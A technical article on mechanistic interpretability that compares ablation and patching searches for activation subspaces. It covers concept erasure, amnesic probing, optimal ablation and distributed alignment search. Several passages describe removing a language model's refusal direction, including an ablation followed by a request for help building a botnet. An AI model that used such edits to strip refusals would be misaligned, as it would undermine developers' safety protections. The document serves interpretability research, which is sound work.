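# Ablation-based and patching-based searches for the subspaces that carry a model's behaviour

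## Subspaces, ablation and patching: what the two interventions do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the network's internal values during a run and records how the output changes. Ablation removes part of the network's internal state. Patching replaces that part with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Researchers use both to test where behaviours such as refusing a harmful request or completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" come from. They also use both in automatic searches for a small part of the internal state that carries the whole behaviour. The two kinds of search often return different answers for the same network, partly because ablation and patching change a vector in different ways.

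### Activations and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, typically a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position. In a transformer the layers add to this vector instead of replacing it. For the activation x at a given position, and leaving out some details such as normalisation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

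x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Because it is a sum, whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

A model can encode a piece of information in one coordinate of an activation vector, along a line that mixes many coordinates, or across a plane. The general term is a subspace, a set of activation vectors closed under addition and scaling. A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, given by a unit vector v. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a "feature" of a network as simply a subspace, and treat whether the feature means anything to a human as a separate, empirical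 question.

Every subspace has a projection P, the matrix that maps a vector to its part inside the subspace. For a single direction, given by a unit vector v, Px = (v·x)v, where the dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v. The remainder, (I − P)x, is perpendicular to the subspace, where I is the identity matrix.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1. Its first layer only rotates the input by 20 degrees, which gives the two-coordinate activation x = p(0.94, 0.34) + q(−0.34, 0.94). The output is the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.8, and a positive score means "true".

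| Input (p, q) | Activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

The direction v = (0.94, 0.34) holds p, because v·x equals p on all four inputs, up to rounding. Neither coordinate holds p or q by itself.

### The three interventions

Ablation keeps the remainder and overwrites the part inside the subspace with a fixed value:

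x′ = (I − P)x + Pc

Here c is a vector that does not depend on the input, and Pc is the reference value. Common choices are zero and the mean over a dataset, and the choice can change the result. Directional ablation usually means ablating a single direction with c = 0. On the input (1, 1), the activation (0.60, 1.28) has the component (0.94, 0.34) along v. Setting that component to zero leaves (−0.34, 0.94), which lowers the score from 0.08 to −1.20 and changes the answer to "false". The component's mean over the four inputs is half of v. Replacing the component with this mean instead gives (0.13, 1.11) and a score of −0.56, so the answer is also "false".

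Patching takes the overwritten part from a second input:

x′ = (I − P)x_base + P x_source

The base is the input whose run the researcher changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new values. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, the base activation (−0.34, 0.94) has no component along v, so patching keeps all of it and adds the source's component, (0.94, 0.34). The result is (0.60, 1.28), with a score of 0.08 and the answer "true". This is what should happen if v holds p, since switching p from 0 to 1 in the base turns it into (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate instead of the component along v gives (0.60, 0.94), with a score of −0.26 and the answer "false". Someone who patched only single neurons would wrongly conclude that this network has no separate representation of p. Geiger and colleagues designed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the right rotation automatically.

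For one direction v, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the same operation as x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v, so a patch has no effect wherever base and source have the same component along v.

Activation addition skips the overwriting step:

x′ = x + r

Adding r = (0.94, 0.34) to the activation for the input (0, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28), the same result as patching. The two interventions differ on the input (1, 0). There p is already 1, so patching from (1, 1) along v changes nothing, but adding r moves the activation to (1.88, 0.68), which no input produces. The score is then 0.76, and the network answers "true" although q is 0. In their notation, Joshi and colleagues distinguish patching and zero ablation, which set their target to a specified value, from adding a vector, which shifts the target from its existing value.

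Replacing P x_source with Pc in the patching formula gives the ablation formula, so ablation is a patch whose source is a constant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list zero and mean ablation among the patching techniques. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that "activation patching" is sometimes used as a name for ablation.

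In practice, ablation and patching differ in the value they write into the subspace and in the inputs researchers test. Ablation writes in a constant, which carries no information about any input, while patching writes in the value the subspace had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating part of the activations does damage if that part matters for any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. Researchers ablate on inputs where the model shows the behaviour, to find out whether it stops, and patch into inputs where the model doesn't, to find out whether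 it appears.

A patch can also run the other way, from an input without the behaviour into one with it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and use it where others would ablate. They call the opposite patch, which restores the behaviour, denoising.

### Necessary and sufficient subspaces

A subspace is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it stops the behaviour on inputs that normally produce it. It is sufficient if patching it produces the behaviour on inputs that normally don't. Both properties come in degrees, because researchers measure a behaviour as a rate or score over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

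In the AND network, the direction v is necessary for the answer "true", because ablating it changes the answer on the only input that gives "true". Whether v is also sufficient depends on the base input. It is sufficient when the base is (0, 1), but when the base is (0, 0), the same patch gives (0.94, 0.34), a score of −0.52 and the answer "false". Two experimenters would therefore reach opposite conclusions about sufficiency if one used only base inputs with q = 1 and the other used only base inputs with q = 0.

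The choice of source prompt matters just as much. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) swapped the whole output of the first MLP in GPT-2 small between prompts that call for a fact, and measured how far the answer's score moved relative to its normal variance. The effect was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation ("is a citizen of", "performs"), 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. So this component carries mainly the relation, and using only prompt pairs that shared a relation would have hidden most of its effect. Zero ablation ranked the component only ninth of 24, while the contrast between the effects of swapping and of zeroing ranked it first.

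The results of both interventions also depend on the rest of the network. If the constant in the toy network is changed from −1.8 to −0.5 and every activation is left as it was, the network computes OR. Ablating v on (1, 1) now gives a score of 0.10, still "true", so v is no longer necessary on that input. Patching v from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives 0.78, also "true", so v has become sufficient there. The subspace and the information in it are the same in both networks, and only how the output layer uses them has changed.

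*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an even simpler example, in which a network writes a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y). Zeroing the first coordinate ruins performance on the task if later layers read that coordinate and has no effect if they read the second, but in both cases y can still be read from the second coordinate. Jiang therefore doesn't count ablating a single direction as a test of necessity, and reserves that term for testing whether the network can do the task once y is unavailable everywhere in the layer. The definition above is weaker, because it concerns the network's dependence on one subspace and leaves open whether the same information exists elsewhere. Duplicates can also make patching results misleading. Makelov and colleagues point out that overwriting a subspace the model uses may leave the output unchanged, because the model also represents the feature elsewhere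 or because a backup component takes over.

The result of an ablation or patch applies only to the site tested, meaning a particular layer, token position and vector. Ablating a component at one layer does not stop later layers from writing it back into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues, who studied refusal, therefore ablated their direction at every layer and position, though they performed activation addition at only one layer. A researcher can also save the wrong vector without noticing. Jiang worked partly with Mamba, a family of sequence models that update a running state instead of using attention. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream as two separate vectors, and the returned stream does not yet include that output. Code that saves only the stream therefore captures it one block early, a relative error of 31 per cent in the middle of the network and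 over 90 per cent at either end. If a researcher finds a direction in one of these vectors but ablates it in the other, the ablation does not test the direction they found.

### What a successful patch establishes

Papers often sum up a successful patch by saying that the patched part is the mechanism for the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that this claims too much. They sort claims by a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from associations in observed data, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals, that is, statements about what would have happened on this very input had something been different. Patching a set of components S supplies evidence of the middle kind. It shows that, averaged over prompts x, the outputs y with S overwritten differ from the normal ones:

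E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

On their account, this identifies S as a sufficient control handle, meaning that a researcher can use it to change the behaviour. It does not show that S is necessary, meaning that the output on a given input x₀ would have been different without S. Nor does it show that S is unique, since another set of components might change the behaviour equally well. To establish uniqueness, a researcher has to specify which alternatives count and rule them out.

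Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, which is open to argument. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with S ablated, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. If the network's output involves no random sampling, comparing the two runs settles whether S was necessary for that prompt and that reference value. Joshi and colleagues are still right that researchers who claim necessity need to state what stays fixed during the intervention. Later layers normally recompute after an ablation and may make up for the loss, so the measured effect depends on whether the researcher lets them. Their practical advice is only to run both denoising and noising, which Heimersheim and Nanda had already recommended.

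It is harder to say how often papers overstate in this way. Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined a small, hand-picked sample of ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. One such assumption for patching is that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and one for ablation is that the intervention removes everything the model represents about the concept.

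The discussion so far assumes that the subspace is known. In the toy network, v follows from the weights, but a real model's activation space has thousands of dimensions, and we have to search for the right direction. An automatic search treats P as the unknown and turns one of the two tests into a loss, a number that the search lowers by adjusting P step by step. The loss can favour subspaces whose ablation stops the behaviour or subspaces whose patched values transfer it. Because the search optimises only for the chosen test, it does not control for anything that test fails to establish. The next question is whether the two losses lead to the same subspace and, if not, what each one favours.

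## Searching for a subspace whose removal stops the behaviour

### The removal loss

A search by removal needs a set of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour, a score B for how strongly it does so, and a dimension k for the subspace. Let M(x) be the model's output on x, and M_P(x) its output when a researcher ablates the subspace with projection P. The search minimises

L(P) = E_behaviour[B(M_P(x))] + λ E_other[KL(M_P(x) ‖ M(x))]

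over all projections P of rank k. The first average runs over inputs that normally show the behaviour, and B might be the probability that the model refuses. The second average is the retain term. It runs over other inputs and measures how far the ablation changes the model's predictions there. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The weight λ sets how much side damage the search accepts. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) uses a retain term of the same form for unlearning, where researchers change a model's weights to make it forget something.

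A researcher can search by gradient descent by writing the projection onto the subspace as P = UUᵀ, where U has k orthonormal columns, and adjusting U. Arditi and colleagues instead picked their refusal direction from a list of difference-in-means candidates.

The AND network shows why the search needs the retain term. On the input (1, 1), ablating v, the direction that holds p, lowers the score from 0.08 to −1.20. Ablating u = (0.57, 0.82), which lies halfway between the activation and the direction the output layer reads, lowers the score the most, to −1.86. A search that only minimises the score therefore returns u, which holds a mixture of p and q.

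Suppose the network has a second output that reads q from the activation along the direction (−0.34, 0.94). Ablating v never affects this output, because v is perpendicular to that direction. Ablating u changes the output from 0 to −0.47 on the input (1, 0) and from 1 to 0.67 on (0, 1). A retain term that covers both outputs on these inputs would penalise ablating u for these changes.

Removing a subspace can leave a real model unable to produce coherent text. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, ablated a refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, and asked it for help building a botnet. The model produced a string of digits and word fragments, which would count as a complete success under a loss that only counts refusals. A search can find such failures more easily when k is large. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues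 (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted 738 random directions from the 768-dimensional activations that feed the word-prediction layer of BERT, an early language model. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 12 per cent, so almost any behaviour that depends on predicting words would have stopped too.

### Removing the behaviour and removing the information

The removal loss measures the model's output and doesn't test whether the concept can still be read from the activations. Methods for concept erasure do test this, by measuring how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can still predict the concept. So when researchers describe ablation as deleting a concept from the model, as they often do, they suggest more than the removal loss measures.

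Erasing information from a model's activations and changing its behaviour can each happen without the other. A model may hold information it never uses, and erasing that information changes no behaviour. Conversely, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives an algebraic argument about edits that shrink some coordinates without setting them to zero. Such an edit is invertible, so a newly trained linear probe can undo it by rescaling its weights. The model's later layers have fixed weights and can't compensate, so their output may change even though the activation still contains the same information.

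Fully deleting a direction can also leave the information in place. In a small transformer that Jiang trained to track the nesting depth of brackets, ablating a probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a probe refitted to the ablated activations still decoded the depth perfectly.

Erasure methods try to close that gap. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step that failed in Jiang's example. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the activations onto the directions the classifier ignores, then repeats both steps on the result. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class. Each round can remove as many directions as there are classes, so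 the total can reach the hundreds.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fixed the number of directions in advance and turned the task into a game, called R-LACE in its practical form. With activations xₙ and labels yₙ, the game is

min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·(I − P)xₙ)

where P has rank k. A linear predictor θ tries to lower its loss ℓ, and the projection tries to raise it. The algorithm alternates between gradient steps for the two players. Projections of a fixed rank don't form a convex set, so during the game it lets P range over a larger convex set of matrices, and it rounds the result to a true projection at the end.

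Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that neither iteration nor a game is necessary for linear erasure. They proved that two conditions are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean activation.
- No predictor of the form Wx + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction.

Equal class means are enough because, for a convex loss, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If the means coincide, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so a constant predictor would do as well.

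Many edits make the class means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For two classes it has a simple form. Let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which I assume here to have an inverse. Then

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Directional ablation of δ with a reference value of zero is x′ = x − δ(δᵀx)/(δᵀδ). Like LEACE, it moves activations along δ and equalises the class means. The two edits differ in how far they move each activation, because LEACE accounts for correlations between coordinates.

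The theorem also explains why Jiang's refitted probes recovered. In the example h = (y, y), the mean activations for y = 0 and y = 1 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ablating the first coordinate leaves these means different, so a new probe succeeds. Ablating the direction of their difference, (1, 1), erases y. For a two-class concept, ablating one direction is therefore enough to prevent any linear probe at that site from recovering the concept, provided it is the difference-in-means direction and not a probe's weight vector.

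The guarantee is exact, but only for the distribution that supplied the means and covariances. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted LEACE on one part of a speech dataset and trained and tested probes on two others. The probes still recovered a substantial amount of the erased information about speech sounds and speakers. When LEACE was fitted on the same data used to train the speaker probes, those probes no longer recovered the erased information.

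*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) identifies two more gaps in the guarantee. The class means can be equal overall but differ within each category of the task, and a linear score may still rank examples usefully when its expected convex loss is no lower than that of a constant prediction. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) had to remove more dimensions to make a concept harder for these classifiers to recover.

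### Amnesic probing: what erasure does to behaviour

Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing to connect the two targets. They erased a linguistic property from BERT's activations with INLP, passed the result to the word-prediction layer and measured the change in accuracy. If the model uses the property to predict words, accuracy should fall.

Deleting coarse part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7. A probe was 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent, compared with 94.0 before. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the damage from deletion (a rank correlation of 0.085).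 The fact that a property is easy to read from an activation is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it there.

How much word-prediction accuracy falls depends heavily on the erasure method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which removes one difference-in-means direction per class. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after each erasure and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94.1.

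| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, INLP removed 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed 41. Removing the same number of random directions did even more damage than INLP, so the INLP result doesn't show that BERT relies on these labels for nearly everything. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls on all three properties, but their effect was much smaller than INLP's, between 7 and 15 points for dependency labels. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses the labels, but most of the damage under INLP came from removing too many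 directions.

INLP sometimes passes this control. Jiang used it on two pretrained models, with a limit of 256 directions, and the relative loss of accuracy was 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces of the same dimension. One of the models was a Mamba that computed whether a binary string has an odd number of ones. Ablating the single probe direction in that model had reduced accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, but the direction carried no more of the activations' variance than a random one, so the near-zero result gave little information about the model.

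### What to write in place of the removed component

Ablation replaces the activation's component in the subspace with a reference value, and each choice of value assumes something about what that component is when the information is absent. Zero ablation assumes that it is zero. This holds exactly in the AND network, where the component along v is zero when p is zero, but it usually doesn't hold in a language model. Marshall and colleagues note that typical activations lie far from the origin, and that the usual level of most behaviours in a network is not "none".

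Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the dataset and deletes what varies. So does resampling, which copies the value from a randomly chosen input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how this differs from zero ablation, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the network supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Both results are correct, but they concern different tasks, and only the task tested by zero ablation includes working out the positions.

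The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. If a researcher studying refusal averages only over harmful requests, the mean will be the typical value for a harmful request. Replacing the subspace's activations with that mean may leave refusal intact even if the subspace is the one that signals harm.

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the model needs, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing: the model then treats the input as a different one, or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. To isolate deletion, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant

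a* = argmin_a E[ℒ(M_a(X), M(X))]

where M_a is the model with the component fixed at a, and ℒ measures the distance from the original model's output. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and each constant in the mixture has at least as high an expected loss as a*.

Researchers tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model completes the sentence with the recipient's name. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured with those three methods therefore came from the values they inserted.

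The choice of ablation value matters more for a search than for a single test. A search that uses zero ablation can lower its loss by finding a subspace where zero is an especially disruptive value, even if the subspace holds little information about the behaviour. Refitting the best constant for every candidate subspace would remove that advantage, but it would require a second optimisation inside the first. The dataset used to fit the constant would again have to include inputs without the behaviour, because otherwise the best constant would be one that preserves the behaviour.

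Marshall and colleagues chose a reference value that stands for absence explicitly. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation on examples with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean on examples without it. Their affine concept editing is

x′ = (I − P)x + Pμ⁻ + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where P projects onto the difference-in-means direction. With α = 0, the component takes its average value on examples without the behaviour, and with α = 1, its average value on examples with it. In the RWKV model that had produced gibberish under zero ablation, the edit with α = 0 gave a fluent answer to the same request. The direction was the same in both cases, so the reference value had caused the collapse.

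The correction makes necessity harder to test, because writing in Pμ⁻ gives the later layers a signal that the behaviour's trigger is absent. The behaviour may then stop because of that signal rather than the loss of the original one. An affine edit with α = 0 is close to a patch from an average behaviour-free input. It is a good way to turn a behaviour off, but optimal ablation comes closer to measuring what the model loses without the component.

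### One layer or every layer

Later layers can write an ablated direction back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction fitted at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a language model. The behaviour under study was a response mode labelled "derail". On 50 test items, 14 responses stopped showing it and 2 started. When the fitting and test items were swapped, 18 stopped and none started. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a more thorough version, which projects the direction out at three points in every layer.

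Ablating a direction at every layer tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without ever using that direction, but it can't show where the model uses it. This method also assumes that the direction plays the same role throughout the network, and it edits many more places where it could disrupt something else. Marshall and colleagues edited the output of a single layer near the middle of each model, at all token positions, and found that editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

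Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The model's accuracy fell most at layer 11 when they used LEACE and at layer 6 when they used INLP. But INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so the INLP peak may reflect where the model is most sensitive to large deletions more than where it relies on part-of-speech information.

Concept scrubbing erases the information from every layer. It fits an eraser for the first layer, runs the edited activations through that layer, fits the next eraser on the result, and repeats this through the remaining layers. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

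In Pythia 12B, however, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should do better than that, so scrubbing must also have disrupted other computations.

### Controls with random directions and unrelated tasks

Ablation could reduce a behaviour simply by damaging the model in general, so the usual control is to ablate random directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that in its first test this control did not change the behaviour, although it was strong enough to change the wording of 42 of 50 responses.

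Random directions are often too weak a control. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/d of the activation's squared length, and d is often in the thousands. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that ablating concept directions removed a mean of 66 per cent of the separation between classes, while ablating random ones removed only about 1/d. This contrast shows that the choice of direction matters, but deleting any direction with a large variance might do similar damage. To test this, Jiang also ablated random directions whose variance was within 20 per cent of the probe direction's. In all 32 cases, this reduced the model's relative accuracy by at most 0.004.

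Other controls test the procedure that found the direction. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) includes ablations of directions fitted to shuffled labels. The capitulation study's negative control was a direction that had failed its validation test.

Testing on separate data is as important as comparing against random directions. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing 3 of 4,096 directions lowered a probe's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 per cent on the data used to find them, while removing random directions had no effect. On held-out data, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, because the directions had been overfitted to the original data.

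None of these controls shows that a subspace is specific to the behaviour, since a model may depend on the same subspace for everything it does. To check this, researchers have to test the ablated model on unrelated tasks. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) reports such a test on a model that controls robots from images and instructions. Ablating a four-dimensional subspace that a probe had linked to basic movements cut success on few-shot tasks to 0.30, compared with 0.60 when random subspaces were ablated. Success on tasks from the training distribution fell only from 0.84 to 0.79.

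Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, carried out the most systematic comparison of this kind, although they ablated whole components and single neurons, not subspaces. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five language models. For each task they collected the components that recurred across examples (the task's circuit) and defined its necessity as

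[accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated] / accuracy of the intact model

The random set matched the circuit in size and in its mix of attention heads and MLPs. The specificity gap measured how much more accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was ablated than when the circuits of the other five tasks were ablated.

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs passed the necessity test on most tasks, but their specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. Ablating a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. For circuits of individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of those neurons recurred from one example to the next.

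Li and Subramani caution that their results apply less directly to directions in activation space, which can be much narrower than a whole MLP. But a removal search has the same problem whenever its retain term covers only easy or generic text. If the retained inputs include other tasks of similar difficulty, the retain term penalises the search for choosing a subspace that all of them need.

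## Searching for a subspace whose transplanted values carry the behaviour

A patching-based search requires a prediction of how the output should change, whereas an ablation-based search requires only a score for the behaviour. The prediction is necessary because a patch can change the output in many ways, and only some of them suggest that the subspace carries the variable of interest. The standard method is the distributed alignment search (DAS) of Geiger and colleagues, which looks for a subspace whose patched values change the output as a stated hypothesis predicts.

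### From a hypothesis to a loss

The hypothesis is a small program that solves the same task as the network and has named intermediate variables. For the AND network, the program stores p and q separately and then returns "p and q". It also determines what the answer should be if one variable's value came from a different input. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's p with the source's p gives p = 1 and q = 1, so the program returns "true", which is the pair's counterfactual label. The network answers "false" on both inputs, so a patch can't produce this label by copying either answer.

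DAS learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates activations without changing lengths or angles. The first k rotated coordinates stand for the variable under test. The patch replaces these coordinates with the source's and rotates the result back:

x′ = Rᵀ[(I − D)R x_base + D R x_source]

Here D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. With P = RᵀDR, this is the patching formula given earlier. The loss is the cross-entropy between the patched network's output and the counterfactual label, summed over pairs:

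L(R) = −Σ log p(label | x′)

The gradient passes back through the network's later layers, but training changes only R. The researcher chooses the layer, the token position and k before training, and afterwards measures interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network's answer matches the label.

For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, R has 16.8 million entries, but a patch of one variable depends only on the k rows that define the subspace. Some later studies therefore train only those rows. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) describes a 1,000-step search of this kind for a subspace that encodes whether language is metaphorical. The search alternated between patching literal activations into metaphorical prompts and the reverse. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports searches with k fixed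 at 1.

### One pair through a training step

In the AND network, the angle θ fixes the direction v = (cos θ, sin θ), so DAS has only one number to adjust. The direction that holds p lies at 20 degrees. Suppose the search starts at 0 degrees, the direction of the first neuron, and draws the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), for which the label is "true".

1. Patching the first neuron gives a score of −0.26, as in the earlier example.
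2. If a sigmoid function converts scores to probabilities, "true" has probability 0.435 and the loss is 0.83.
3. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is −0.72 per radian. With a step size of 0.2, θ rises to 8.3 degrees.
4. The same patch along the new direction gives a score of −0.09, and the loss falls to 0.74.

Training on this pair alone would move θ past 20 degrees to 32.5 degrees, where the pair's loss is lowest. At that angle, patching from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives a score of −0.15 and the answer "false", although the label is "true". The search therefore needs both pairs to stay near the right direction. Even with both, interchange accuracy doesn't determine the direction exactly, because every angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the correct answer on all 16 possible pairs.

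### Learning the size of the subspace

Choosing k by trial and error is expensive, since an activation with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 sizes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the ones and zeros in D with a soft mask. For a single variable whose block starts at the first rotated coordinate, the mask is approximately

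mᵢ = sigmoid((b − i)/β)

where i numbers the coordinates, b is a trainable boundary and β is a temperature. The patched value of coordinate i is a mixture, with weight mᵢ on the source and 1 − mᵢ on the base.

Training starts with a high temperature β and gradually lowers it, from 50 to 0.1 in a study of pronouns discussed below. At β = 50, a coordinate ten places inside the boundary has a weight of 0.55 and one ten places outside has 0.45, so many coordinates influence where b moves. At β = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues round the mask to ones and zeros, which makes the patched region a true subspace again. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes an alternative that assigns each rotated coordinate to one of several variables or to a group that no patch touches.

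The loss in Wu and colleagues' paper does not penalise large subspaces. In their successful runs, each variable still ended up with only 5 to 10 per cent of the activation, and interchange accuracy stayed stable as the subspace shrank.

### Why copying the whole activation can succeed

If k equals the full dimension of the activation, the rotation no longer matters and the patch copies the whole activation. In a feedforward network, where later computation depends only on the patched layer, the output becomes the source's output. The patch therefore succeeds on every pair whose counterfactual label matches the source's output. In the AND network with base (0, 1), it gives the predicted "true" when the source is (1, 1) but fails when the source is (1, 0).

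A patch in a transformer usually replaces the values at one token position and leaves the others at their base values. It still copies everything the model has computed at that position. In the last layers, what it copies at the final position includes the answer.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes whole-activation patching as a baseline. Its hypothesis for multiple-choice questions is that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Some source prompts differ from the base prompt in both the correct position and the letters used. For these prompts, patching the position should produce the letter that the base prompt has at the source's correct position, while patching the answer should produce the source's correct letter.

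The benchmark also tests whether a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, patching the source's carry into the base should change the carry from 1 to 0 and the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives interchange accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice columns use school science questions.

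| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

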